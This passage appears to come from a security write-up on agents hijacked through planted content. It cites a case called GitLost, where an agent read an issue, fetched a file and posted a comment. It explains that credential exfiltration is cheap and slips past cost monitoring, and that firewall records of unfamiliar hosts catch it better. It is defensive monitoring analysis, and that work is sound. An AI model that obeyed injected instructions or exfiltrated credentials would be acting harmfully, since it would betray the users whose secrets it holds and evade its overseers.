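But a harmful act can cost very little. Sending a file of credentials to an outside server takes one command, and an average call in the example run costs four cents. In GitLost, the agent only had to read an issue, fetch a file and post a comment. A hijacked agent that then drops its real task may even cost less than usual, but a low cost would not by itself reveal the attack, because the documentation agent's runs are also cheap whenever it finds that the manual is already correct. For short attacks, the firewall's record of an unfamiliar host is a much better warning than the bill.
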